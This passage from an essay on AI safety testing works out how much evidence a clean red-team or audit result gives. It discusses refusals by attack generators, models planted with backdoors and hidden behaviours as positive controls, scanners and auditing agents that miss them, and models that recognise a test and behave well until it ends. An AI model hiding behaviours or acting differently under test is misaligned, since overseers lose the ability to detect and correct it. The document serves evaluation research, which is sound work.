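If the generator refuses to write an attack and the developer records the run as finding nothing, both q₁ and q₀ fall. Suppose the generator refuses half of all requests, regardless of the target. The rates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.45 and 0.05, and the likelihood ratio for one clean run rises from 0.11 to 0.58. A clean run then provides 0.79 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, a loss of about three quarters.

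The Llama attacker that Rahman and colleagues tried completed attacks for only 16% of goals against one target. Even if the completed attacks were as good as the illustrative ones, that completion rate would make q₁ 0.144 and q₀ 0.016. A clean run would then provide 0.2 bits of evidence, and 16 such runs would provide about as much as one clean run with a generator that never refused.

A developer with a reliable refusal log can leave out the refused runs. Each remaining run regains its 3.17 bits, but only if the generator refuses at random. In the bank example, the generator refused 90% of requests for messages full of slurs. Suppose those messages make up 20% of the requests and draw insults 40% of the time, and no other messages draw insults. Without refusals, 100 requests would have a 99.98% chance of drawing at least one insult. With refusals, the chance is 55%. If the developer keeps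 asking until the generator has written 100 prompts, the chance rises only to 73%, because messages full of slurs make up only 3.2% of the set.

### Measuring detection with planted failures

A developer can measure q₁ with a *positive control*, a model that certainly has the failure. The model under test can't serve this purpose, because nobody knows whether it is unsafe. Researchers usually make a positive control by training a model to misbehave in particular circumstances. They then run the complete test on it, with the same generator, number of attempts and judge, and count how often the test finds the planted failure. Running the test on models without the failure measures q₀.

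In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a scanner that looks for *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 sampling settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce examples from the training that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner finds recurring strings in these outputs, ranks them by their effect on the model's internal attention and its responses, and tests the top ten.

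The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that the researchers or others had trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. If q₁ is 36/41 and q₀ is zero, a clean scan divides the odds of this kind of backdoor by about eight. With only 13 clean models tested, q₀ could be as high as 21%, which would reduce the factor to 6.5. The scanner also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

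All 41 models had the same trigger, so they are closer to one group of related trials than to 41 independent ones, and the detection rate may not carry over to other backdoors. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling idea, not the complete scanner, but a scanner that relies on leaked examples would have had little to use.

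Tests that look for planted behaviours through conversation have found fewer of them. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours tested, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an agent 16 times on each of their 56 models. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% using a tool that has another model write varied openings for the target to continue.

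The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model with a naturally occurring failure. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces.

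These percentages also can't serve directly as q₁ for a clean result. The agent always ends with ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the answer would receive ten guesses about every model, including a clean one.

Average detection rates can also mislead developers who repeat a test. With ordinary chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16. If an unsafe model is equally likely to have either behaviour, and the test never raises a false alarm, five runs on an unsafe model would all find nothing 36% of the time, because a test that nearly always misses a behaviour will usually miss it again. Applying the formula to the average detection rate of 50% gives only 3%. Five clean runs should therefore reduce the odds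 that a model is unsafe by a factor of less than three, not 32. Developers need separate detection rates for different kinds of failure.

Detection rates also depend on the size of the failure. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) simulated patterns of error in language models and tested whether an auditing method could confirm them. It confirmed about 80% only when the pattern raised the error rate by roughly 36 to 47 percentage points. *CleanScore* (2026) planted a ten-point advantage for models on the published form of benchmark questions. Its strictest rule detected this advantage in 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another, and gave a false alarm in at most 0.4%. A clean audit under that rule lowers the odds of such an advantage by at most about a tenth.

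### Why the false-alarm rate matters

A test that nearly always reports something can find every planted failure and still provide no evidence when it finds nothing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model identified the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models, compared with 10.0 on flawed ones, partly because some types of prediction model naturally have sudden steps that look like faults. If any reported problem counted as a finding, q₀ would probably be close to q₁. Before running the test, a developer has to decide what counts as a finding.

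The false-alarm rate can exceed the detection rate. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that fixed tests without key knowledge detected a planted behaviour 0% of the time. Automated audits with full knowledge flagged the smallest trained model 40% of the time and its untrained version 70% of the time. At those rates, a clean audit would double the odds that the behaviour was present. Each figure comes from only 20 audits, so chance could explain the difference.

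This problem directly affects inverse methods, because a search can often find some prompt for a target output whether or not anyone planted one. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge was an early positive control. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten secret triggers. Competitors received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

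Recall, which measures how closely the wording of the recovered prompts matches the true triggers, was about 0.16 for the best entries. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind scored about as well. Yet recovered prompts could make the model produce the targets almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). A developer who counted any successful prompt as a detection would have reported near-perfect results without finding the planted triggers.

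Such a count is weak evidence of planting, since Li and colleagues' investigator elicited 98.8% of harmful strings from a model in which nobody had planted them. *ToxScreen* (2026) therefore checks whether the planted trigger ranks first. In its search through single tokens, the trigger did so in 14 of 28 test settings and ranked in the top three in 17. In some of the other settings, ordinary tokens bypassed the model's safety training more often than the trigger did.

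A positive control can also overstate q₁ if the target recognises the test and behaves well until it ends. Kaur points out that the reference model may not do this, in which case a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

### What to report with a clean result

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results depended on each other. Kaur's full reporting template has 22 entries, but readers can begin to weigh a clean result if the developer reports:

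- the generator's version and instructions, and how many requests it refused
- the trial unit, the number of independent trials and the number of failures
- the size of any groups of related prompts, and the correlation within them
- the upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for those groups, and how often the judge misses a failure
- q₁ for each kind of planted failure, with the number of models used to measure it
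- q₀, or an upper limit on it, measured on models without the failure
- the users or testers the result is meant to cover, and the linking assumption that connects the test prompts to theirs
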